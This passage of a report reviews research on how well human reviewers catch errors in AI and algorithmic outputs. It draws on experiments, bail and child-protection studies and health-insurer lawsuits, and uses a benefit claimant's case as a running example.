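An agency can't easily measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, because it usually doesn't know which outputs were wrong. Researchers solve this problem by planting the errors themselves. Their experiments suggest that reviewers catch most errors they can see by comparing two figures on a screen, but miss many that depend on a rule, on expert judgement or on facts from outside the file. Explanations rarely change this unless they lead the reviewer to evidence that could prove the output wrong.

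### Wrong marks and misread figures

The newest of these experiments used an error that was hard to overlook. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers one piece of student work each, with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Each teacher also saw a list showing which of the five answers were right. In the harsh version, four were right, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so it deserved 2. About half the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the mark, and the rest read that an AI system had proposed it.

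| Proposed mark | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark if a colleague proposed it | If an AI proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points off, so on average the teachers removed between a third and just over half of the error in answers already marked for them. After adjusting for differences between teachers, harsh marks ended up 0.3 points further from the fair mark when they were labelled as an AI's than when they were labelled as a colleague's, a 22% larger gap. The label made no detectable difference for lenient marks. That estimate is imprecise, but a combined test also found that the label's effect depended on whether the original mark was too harsh or too lenient.

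Ana Ruiz's fraud flag is a harsh output, so the less reassuring half of this result applies to her. The reason for it is less clear. Goulas and colleagues think strictness made the AI seem competent, but the teachers rated it less able than a colleague in both versions. The effect was larger among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or were confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain.

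Reviewers find some kinds of error much more easily than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Each person checked ten figures, but the researchers counted only the last seven, four of which were wrong.

| Planted error | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|
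| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category in the same table | About 77% |
| Number that breaks the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The definitions were at the bottom of every screen, so participants had what they needed to catch all of these errors. They had the same trouble with a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% left it alone.

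Ana's March figure resembles the errors that most people missed. It breaks a benefit rule but matches the tax record, so a reviewer who checks it against the record will find no discrepancy.

Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to type the correct value whenever they flagged a figure as wrong, while the rest only had to click. Those who had to type flagged fewer figures and let more errors through, but they also left more correct figures alone. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the two groups were equally accurate once the researchers controlled for other differences. The extra step seems to have made people more reluctant to override figures without making them worse at recognising errors. An agency that gives extra weight to wrongful refusals should still worry that the participants who had to type caught fewer errors.

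Beck and colleagues offered some participants an extra 75 pence if they finished in the most accurate tenth, but this had no clear effect. Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 people who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it, mainly because they let fewer errors through.

### Radiologists with a misleading second opinion

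Professional training offers some protection, but less than one might hope. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. Each mammogram came with a BI-RADS category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first 10 suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

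| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with a wrong AI suggestion. But every image came with a suggestion, so the study can't show how many of those images they would have misread on their own. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated and warns against applying the figures directly to hospitals.

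A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, included that missing comparison. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI, which sometimes marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) where there was none. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false alarms as unremarkable in 63% of readings without the AI and 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the lack of change among the very experienced readers is probably partly luck. Still, both studies found that experience with the task reduces the influence of wrong suggestions.

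### Errors that nothing on the screen reveals

People can also fail to correct an error because they have no way to recognise it. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland, most of them students, to predict how American school pupils had ranked in a national maths test. For each of 20 pupils, participants saw nine facts, such as family background and favourite subject, and a recommendation from a statistical model or another person. They knew that the recommendations were off by 15 to 20 percentile places on average. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while 184 could adjust it first.

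People who could adjust the model's recommendations did so 63% of the time, so they weren't just accepting every recommendation. But they adjusted the recommendations with the largest errors, those at least 26 places out, slightly less often than the rest (60% compared with 64%). They also changed them by less, 9.6 places compared with 11.3. Their final predictions were 18.0 places out on average, compared with 17.4 for people who couldn't change the recommendations.

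Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors fail as an "emergency brake", but the participants in their experiment had the same nine facts about each pupil as the model. The model's recommendation was badly wrong when a pupil did much better or worse than pupils with similar profiles usually do, and participants couldn't see that from the profile. They also got no feedback from one pupil to the next. The experiment is good evidence that a second look at the same data adds little, but much weaker evidence about reviewers who can get new information, for example by phoning the claimant.

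*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separately tested the effects of giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions and contextual information the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

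Ana's reviewer could easily make that second mistake. The mismatch between her form and her tax record is the main reason for her score of 0.82, so if he treats the mismatch and the score as separate evidence, he counts the same fact twice. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless people can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to either a human or the AI alone than to a human with AI assistance.

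### Reviewers and discriminatory recommendations

A discriminatory output is harder to classify as an error, because it may be an accurate prediction and still be unlawful. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the largest of these experiments on professionals outside teaching. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how their chosen applicants had performed.

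A third of the professionals worked without a model, a third had a model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told people which model they had, and warned the last group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't make people rely on that model less. They didn't follow either model closely, though. When a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. But the models' small influence still changed who was chosen. Professionals favoured women when working alone, showed no gender preference with the fair model, and favoured men with the discriminatory one. The fair model did not remove discrimination by nationality.

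The pay scheme may explain part of this. In the researchers' checks, the discriminatory hiring model was right 91% of the time and the fair one 85%, so a reviewer who ignored gender gave up some accuracy and possibly some money. In interviews afterwards, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model. A reviewer told to be both accurate and fair needs to know which takes priority when the two conflict.

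The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants followed biased advice much more closely. They chose between job candidates using AI-written CVs and simulated recommendations. Without recommendations, they showed little bias. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants' choices matched them around 90% of the time. The difference between 55% and 90% is a reason not to apply one system's compliance figure to another.

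Officials may be warier than either group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of their performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, with members of the public, people followed a low prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. The researchers suspect that a recent national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made them more cautious. If so, the effect could fade.

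Together with the work on teachers and pupils, this suggests that part of what people call automation bias is deference to any answer reviewers have already been given. Sele and Chugunova's participants were as likely to leave a person's recommendation unchanged as a model's, though they made larger changes to a person's. Ana's reviewer might not be much more critical of a junior caseworker's draft than of the fraud model's output.

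### Why people miss rare errors

Most of these experiments showed reviewers far more errors than a working system would produce. Every mark that the Greek teachers saw was wrong, as were more than half of the emissions figures that counted and 12 of the 40 mammogram suggestions. A reviewer of a good model may go all day without seeing a mistake, and there is strong evidence from other fields that people are more likely to miss things they rarely see.

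Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task much like screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They gave up looking sooner when tools were rare, although the pictures were no harder.

Giving up sooner can be reasonable when errors are rare, because the best threshold for overriding rises as errors become rarer. Suppose a reviewer is as able as the one in the earlier example, who caught 40% of errors and spoiled 2% of correct outputs, and always sets his threshold to minimize total mistakes. With the same skill and effort, he will catch two-thirds of the errors if 30% of outputs are wrong, as in the later mammograms, just under a quarter if 5% are wrong, and about one in twenty if 1% are wrong.

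Two other things make this worse in an office. A reviewer who keeps finding nothing wrong in the files has less reason to read the next one carefully. Nobody tells him about the errors he missed, so he can't learn that his threshold is too high. If 4% of fraud refusals are wrong, one or two of the forty flags Ana's reviewer sees are wrong, and he never finds out which unless the claimant appeals.

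How quickly a good record makes people less careful is less clear. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions to establish the system's credibility. Beck and colleagues tested a shorter run by making the first three figures either all right or all wrong, and found no effect on how people treated the rest. But three figures are a very short record compared with a year of fraud flags. Experiments with many planted errors therefore probably overstate the share of errors the same people would catch at an agency whose model is right 99% of the time.

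### Whether people with a model beat the better of the two

A reviewer who misses many errors can still be worth having if the reviewer and the model do better together than either would alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

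The average combines two very different results. Combining people and AI usually brought a gain where people were better than the AI to begin with, and a loss where the AI was better. One likely reason is that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between set options, as a benefits reviewer does when classifying a case. Results were more favourable when people wrote or designed something, though few of the experiments involved such tasks.

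The experiments in that analysis were published between 2020 and 2023, and models have improved a lot since. That alone should make the result worse for reviewers, because the AI will more often outperform them. But a 2026 trial shows that a worse result isn't inevitable.

Courts in the United States grant millions of default judgments a year, in which a creditor wins because the other side didn't respond. Before granting one, the court is supposed to check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with judges and staff of the Los Angeles court to build an AI assistant for this check (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). For each requirement, the assistant recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the passages in the file that support its answer.

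The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 real debt cases, with up to ten minutes a case. Half the reviews came from students who had the assistant. Their average accuracy across requirements was 5.3 percentage points higher than that of students without it, a relative gain of 6.0%, and they took 25.9% less time. The errors this time were the assistant's own mistakes and real defects in creditors' papers, rather than planted ones.

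| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of owners of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

On six of the seven requirements, students with the assistant did at least slightly better than the assistant alone, although the researchers couldn't rule out chance. The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly, but they gained more from the correct recommendations they accepted than they lost from the wrong ones.

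The assistant also helped students find defects that would harm a debtor. In 18 of the reviews, a creditor asked the court for more than its complaint had claimed. Students alone caught 61% of these, and students with the assistant caught 94%. Only 11 defects were serious enough to stop the judgment. Students alone caught 73% of them, and students with the assistant caught 82%.

These results are encouraging and the task was fairly realistic, but the students were new to debt cases and had far more time than court staff, who spend about four minutes on each. The assistant also ran on GPT-4.1, which newer models have long surpassed. A stronger model would probably leave fewer mistakes for a person to catch, and nobody has tested whether the students would still improve its results.

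### Explanations that make an output more convincing

The law students saw explanations and caught most of the assistant's mistakes. In most other experiments, explanations have done little to raise the share of mistakes that reviewers caught, and in some they have lowered it.

Seeing how a model works can make people worse at correcting its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw every input and its weight, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. People who saw the weights of a small model were better at working out what it would predict, but worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers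 suspect that the extra numbers distracted them from how unusual the apartment was. A points table might likewise help Ana's reviewer understand her score without making him more likely to notice two months without pay.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, chose tasks at which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other and explanations had a better chance of helping. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were favourable, and answered questions from a law school admission test. With the AI's help, they did better than either people or the AI alone. Explanations did not increase that gain, but made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

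Doctors didn't do much better with a model whose errors followed a consistent pattern. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure. Some of the models were deliberately biased, for example to predict heart failure in patients with a high body mass index. The explanation was a heat map on the chest X-ray, which for a biased model marked areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. Clinicians were right 73% of the time without any model.

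| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 |
| Ordinary model with heat map | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 |

Although the heat maps showed that something was wrong, they recovered only about two of the eleven points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians can see where a heat map is brightest, but to recognize it as a warning, they have to ask why the model would rely on that area, and few people do that in the middle of a diagnosis.

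Practice with a model doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, describes their experiment in which people failed to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Gaudeul and colleagues also showed their professionals the weight of each characteristic, including gender and nationality, so people could see the discrimination when they followed the recommendations.

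Explanations in fluent prose have the same weakness. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. People relied more on the model's answers when it explained them, whether they were right or wrong. They relied less on the wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contained contradictions.

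### Explanations a reviewer can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2024) argues that explanations help people decide well only if they make the AI's answer easier to verify. Most explanations describe how the model reached its output, and that description can look just as sensible when the output is wrong. A useful explanation gives the reviewer something that would be different if the output were wrong and that takes less effort to check than the whole case.

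Overall accuracy can conceal which kind an agency has bought. Suppose that reviewers check 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong:

| Explanation | Catch rate | False override rate | Errors missed | Correct outputs spoiled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 10% | 50 | 90 | 140 |
| Persuasive | 35% | 5% | 65 | 45 | 110 |
| Checkable | 70% | 5% | 30 | 45 | 75 |

The persuasive explanation reduces the total from 140 to 110 by making reviewers agree with the model more often, but they also miss 15 more of its errors. A vendor could honestly advertise the lower total. If those additional errors are wrongful refusals, though, the explanation has weakened the safeguard it was supposed to support. An agency can detect this only by looking separately at how reviewers handle wrong outputs.

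Worledge and colleagues designed their assistant with this distinction in mind. It finds passages relevant to a requirement, confirms that they appear in the file, and then writes its recommendation. A student who reads that the last payment was on 4 December 2022 can open the page and see whether the complaint gives that date. The assistant saved the most time on requirements like this one, where the relevant fact is somewhere in a file of about 55 pages and is easy to check once found. The saving was smaller and less certain for checking the chain of owners, which takes more reasoning than searching.

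Nielsen and colleagues (2024) had 206 law students read legal complaints with either AI summaries or AI highlighting. Highlighting cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting leaves the original words in front of the reader, who would have to go back and find them to check a summary.

An accurate citation can support a wrong decision. If Ana's reviewer had seen "March earnings: 2,700 euros" with a link to the tax record, he would have clicked the link, found the figure and confirmed the refusal with more confidence. The system had copied the record correctly, which is what a citation lets a reviewer check.

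Tying the citation to the rule would have helped more. The court assistant checks each legal requirement and flags any for which it finds inadequate evidence. For Ana, the requirement would be that she earned more than 1,200 euros for work done in March. The tax record shows when her employer paid her, not when she did the work, so the assistant should flag this as unproven, and the reviewer would know to ask her for a payslip.

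## What reviewers do in courts, child protection and health insurance

Experiments leave out much of what shapes a reviewer's work. A judge or caseworker may have information about the case that the model lacks, has a queue of other cases, and answers to a supervisor or to voters. It is also often hard to tell whether a real decision was right. In studies of reviewers at work, the bail judges studied mostly did worse than the risk score they overrode, while the child protection workers probably did better than the score they overrode.

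### Errors that a decision hides

A court can learn whether a defendant will miss a hearing or be arrested again only if the judge releases him before trial. Nobody can find out whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble, so a judge who detained everyone would have no visible errors. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they can see.

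One solution is to choose at random which cases come with a score. Two large random groups contain about the same number of people who would behave if released, so that unknown number cancels out when researchers compare the groups. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use this to measure whether a score reduces errors. In an invented example, each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom N would behave:

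| | Judge without score | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 |
| Released and misbehaved | 140 | 130 |
| Released and behaved | 560 | 590 |
| Detained needlessly | N − 560 | N − 590 |
| Total errors | N − 420 | N − 460 |

The score prevented 40 errors, although nobody knows N or either total.

Where courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, researchers can also compare a judge's decisions with releases based on risk scores alone. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) takes a judge who releases, say, 80% of defendants and estimates the misconduct rate if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Judges detained some of those people, so the paper estimates the missing outcomes using cases from more lenient judges. Suppose judges who release 90% of this low-scoring group see misconduct from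 18% of those they release, and judges who release 95% see it from 19%. A straight line through those figures suggests 20% if everyone in the group were released. If 22% of the people the original judge released misbehaved, she chose worse than the score would have. She can't look better just by detaining more people, because the comparison holds the release rate fixed.

### Judges who override a risk score

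Angelova and colleagues applied this method to 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining, overriding it in 18% of cases. The rate of misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest, was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the court had released the same number of people by the algorithm's scores. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

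All the judges saw a report with details that the algorithm didn't use, such as a full description of the charges. They usually made up their minds before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a question to the defendant. The extra details seem to have helped only the better judges. In a survey, those judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing the case of someone else arrested for serious violence while on release.

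A court can't let only its best judges override the score, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to show which judges were best. The better judges were similar to the others in experience and politics, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement.

The findings were more favorable to the judge in a trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues in Dane County, Wisconsin. A program recommended either cash bail or release without a deposit, and the judge saw its recommendation in a random half of 1,891 cases. The judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30% of cases when it was hidden and 24.5% when it was visible. An override rate of about a quarter is therefore weak evidence of how much the judge relied on the program, since the two would have agreed most of the time anyway. Seeing the recommendation didn't measurably reduce the judge's errors, and always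 following it would have increased them, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved without it.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Wisconsin trial covered one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) note in *Better Together?* when discussing an earlier analysis of the trial. The trial also penalized the program for severity, while Angelova and colleagues removed differences in severity by fixing the release rate. A program can recommend bail too often and still rank people by risk better than a judge does.

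An override isn't necessarily a mistake if the reviewer has an aim the model wasn't built to serve. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studied a score that Virginia introduced to keep low-risk, nonviolent offenders out of prison. Judges diverted fewer than half of the offenders recommended for diversion. The score changed who went to prison but not the overall incarceration rate for these offenders, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

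Part of the explanation is that judges were lenient towards young defendants, who get high scores because age is a strong predictor of reoffending. Use of the score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but the increase would have been 15 points if judges had always followed it. This leniency would count as error in a study that looked only at reoffending, although courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. It is harder to defend judges' more frequent leniency towards high-scoring white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score.

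Judges also think about who will blame them. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She suggests that judges risk less blame if a defendant offends because they can point to the recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. In both cases, judges have reasons to comply whether or not the recommendation is right. That may help explain why the review *Man and machine* (2026) finds that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

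### Child protection workers and a faulty score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff at a county hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016 a program has scored most reports from 1 to 20, using county records to predict whether the county will remove a child from home or receive another report. Staff must investigate the reports with the highest scores unless a supervisor approves an exception.

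For more than a year, a fault returned zeros for some records, so the program showed wrong scores for some families. This let De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) study errors that no ethics board would have allowed them to plant in live cases. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, they recalculated the correct scores and checked whether staff had noticed the errors.

Staff often did not follow scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15 but the correct one was higher, they investigated almost 60% of cases, compared with about 30% of other cases in the same range. These investigations were also more often justified, with more than half leading the county to offer services to the family, compared with 15% of the others.

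Staff were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They treated overestimated cases differently only at the top of the scale, and even there they investigated 57% of the families whom the fault had wrongly marked as mandatory, compared with 66% of all families with that mark. A family with the wrong score may still need a visit, so the other 43% isn't the share of errors that staff caught. Ana Ruiz's fraud score was also too high, so the staff's weaker performance on overestimates is the closer comparison for her case.

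De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why staff resisted at all. Staff could still open the county's records, which held the correct history, and they had learned to do the job before the program was introduced. The screen also gave a score with no explanation. An explanation might have revealed the zeros, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to check the records.

The most important information the model lacked was the report itself. For *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed 13 of the county's staff. One complained that the score ignored the allegation, even if it was "Dad killed Mom in front of the kids". Another described a family that staff had just investigated and cleared. An anonymous caller then repeated the story, which produced another high score.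 In a case the researchers watched, the score was 20, but the child was already in custody, so an investigation would have achieved nothing.

Staff also thought the program overrated families who used public services, since private therapy leaves no trace in county records. Black families have more contact with such services on average, so correcting for this would reduce the racial gap in investigations even if nobody set out to do so. After the county supplied better data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the numbers in an *Extended Analysis*:

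| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the program | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Staff with the program | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Program alone, investigating every score of 15 or more | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

Staff kept the racial gap far below what full automation would have produced, but it was hardly smaller than before they had the program. Rittenhouse (2026) reports that the program reduced racial disparities in screening and in removals from home, so the program's own effect remains uncertain. The accuracy comparison is even less settled. The program alone was 4.5 points more accurate than the staff in the original data but 2 points less accurate in the corrected data, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is better.

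A randomised trial by Grimon and Mills, covering 4,681 cases in another county, provides stronger evidence that a score can help. Teams of about five workers met each morning to decide which families to investigate, and could consult a score in some cases. Access to the score reduced children's later hospital admissions for injuries by 21%, without increasing the number of investigations. The hospital data largely avoid the selective labels problem, because an injured child appears in them whether or not anyone investigated the family.

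The teams didn't choose which cases to investigate by score alone. Their notes suggest that the score saved them effort looking up a family's history and led them to discuss what had changed. The researchers estimate that the teams did better than the score alone would have, though they couldn't test this directly because the law required a person to decide. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) also found benefits in a trial of 4,752 referrals. Supervisors with a score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Reports are weaker evidence than hospital admissions because many maltreated children are never reported.

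### Health insurers' refusals

The public evidence on health insurers comes mainly from lawsuits and leaked documents, and some of the best-known figures are allegations. Potter (2026), a critic of the industry, summarises the main cases in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*. In a suit against Cigna, the plaintiffs allege that a system called PxDx let doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. If this is true, the doctors couldn't have read the patients' files, and their signatures added nothing to the system's output.

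The suit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a program that estimates how many days of care a patient needs by comparing the patient with about six million others. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter reports, citing internal documents, that naviHealth, the subsidiary behind the program, set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. Staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to the average stay, a reviewer could have extended one patient's stay only by shortening another's.

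The figures on appeals need similar care:

| Figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| Patients won about 90% of appeals against nH Predict refusals, but only 0.2% appealed | Allegation in the UnitedHealth complaint |
| Private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests in 2023; patients appealed about 12% of refusals and won more than 80% of those appeals | Data on all refusals, whether or not a model played a part |

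The widely quoted "90% error rate" comes from the lawsuit, where it refers to the share of appeals that patients won. On the alleged figures, every 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the other 99,800 refusals would go unexamined. This is the selective labels problem again, because errors are revealed only on appeal, and the few patients who appeal may have unusually strong cases.

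In the national data, plans eventually reversed more than 300,000 refusals, nearly a tenth of the total. Some patients may have won because they sent new records, so a reversal doesn't always mean the first reviewer was careless. But an insurer that reverses so many refusals has reason to doubt its initial review, and it can't assume that the people who didn't appeal had weak cases.

No trial has tested the allegations against UnitedHealth. A federal judge in Minnesota let some of the claims proceed in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. In March 2026, Law360 reports, the court ordered the company to hand over internal records about whether its designers meant the program to override doctors' judgement. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for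 treating the case as a class action. In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a defence, according to *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026). Separate suits against Cigna and against Humana, which also used nH Predict, were still under way at the end of September.

### Conditions that helped reviewers

No study has varied the conditions of review one at a time across these settings, so comparing the settings can only suggest why some reviewers did better. The clearest difference is in the information reviewers had. In child protection, the scores summarised a family's past, while the caller described what was happening now. Bail judges also had extra details, but mostly on paper, and few judges could tell which details mattered.

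Child protection workers also had colleagues who could correct them. In Allegheny, a supervisor read each report after the caseworker and could ask for missing facts, and staff often discussed doubtful cases. A bail judge who has just heard about a violent crime, by contrast, decides the next case alone. Grimon and Mills found that the score improved equity more when larger teams used it, although the county didn't assign workers to teams at random.

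Reviewers need to be able to disagree without being punished for it. Allegheny required staff to get approval before dropping a mandatory case, but they dropped between a fifth and a third of these cases, depending on the data. If the reports about naviHealth are accurate, its staff risked being disciplined or fired for much smaller departures from a prediction.

The interests of the reviewer's employer matter too. A child protection agency can investigate only so many families, so a needless visit uses up time that another child may need. An insurer, like Ana's benefit agency, saves money on a wrongful refusal unless the person appeals.

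## Designing a review and testing that it works

Ana Ruiz's agency could give its reviewers the conditions that helped reviewers elsewhere, such as better information and freedom to disagree. Each change takes time or money, and much of the evidence comes from other kinds of work, so the agency would also have to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

### Which cases to review and what to show

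A risk score can help an agency choose which files to review, but it doesn't identify what to check in them. A note that Ana's March pay was exactly three times the wage on her form would help her reviewer more than a score of 0.82. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* compared review by risk score alone with a system in which a language model also flags specific discrepancies, such as wages that don't match a payslip. In the simulation, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as using both. The study assumed that a reviewer needs ten minutes to search one part of a case and succeeds half the time, but needs five minutes to check a flag and corrects 80% of the real errors flagged. The combination also cost less under many other assumptions, though the flagging system was hypothetical.

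Agencies often send reviewers the outputs a model seems least sure about. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested such a rule on eight setups of the language model GPT-4o, which sorted 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. All eight were right 68% to 70% of the time. Sending a person every output with a confidence score below 0.99 would have meant reviewing 41.0% of outputs in one setup and 0.9% in another. In the second, nearly a third of the outputs that skipped review were wrong. Part of the difference may arise because the test sometimes read the scores before the model had reached its final answer. An agency could easily make the same mistake, so it should check a sample of the cases its rule doesn't send to review.

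Reviewers also need evidence that the model didn't use. In Allegheny County, staff could resist some of the faulty scores partly because they could open the correct records. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making (2025)* reports an experiment in which a model helped people more when it had more information that their own judgements lacked. Reviewers should likewise add more when they have information that the model lacks, although the experiment didn't test that. Showing Ana's pay for January and February would take the agency little work. Asking her for a payslip would take staff time and delay the decision, including for claimants who were correctly refused.

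### Judging before seeing the output

Reviewers who record their own view first can't simply adopt the model's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own decision, waiting 30 seconds or clicking to request it.

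| Chose the right ingredient to replace | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

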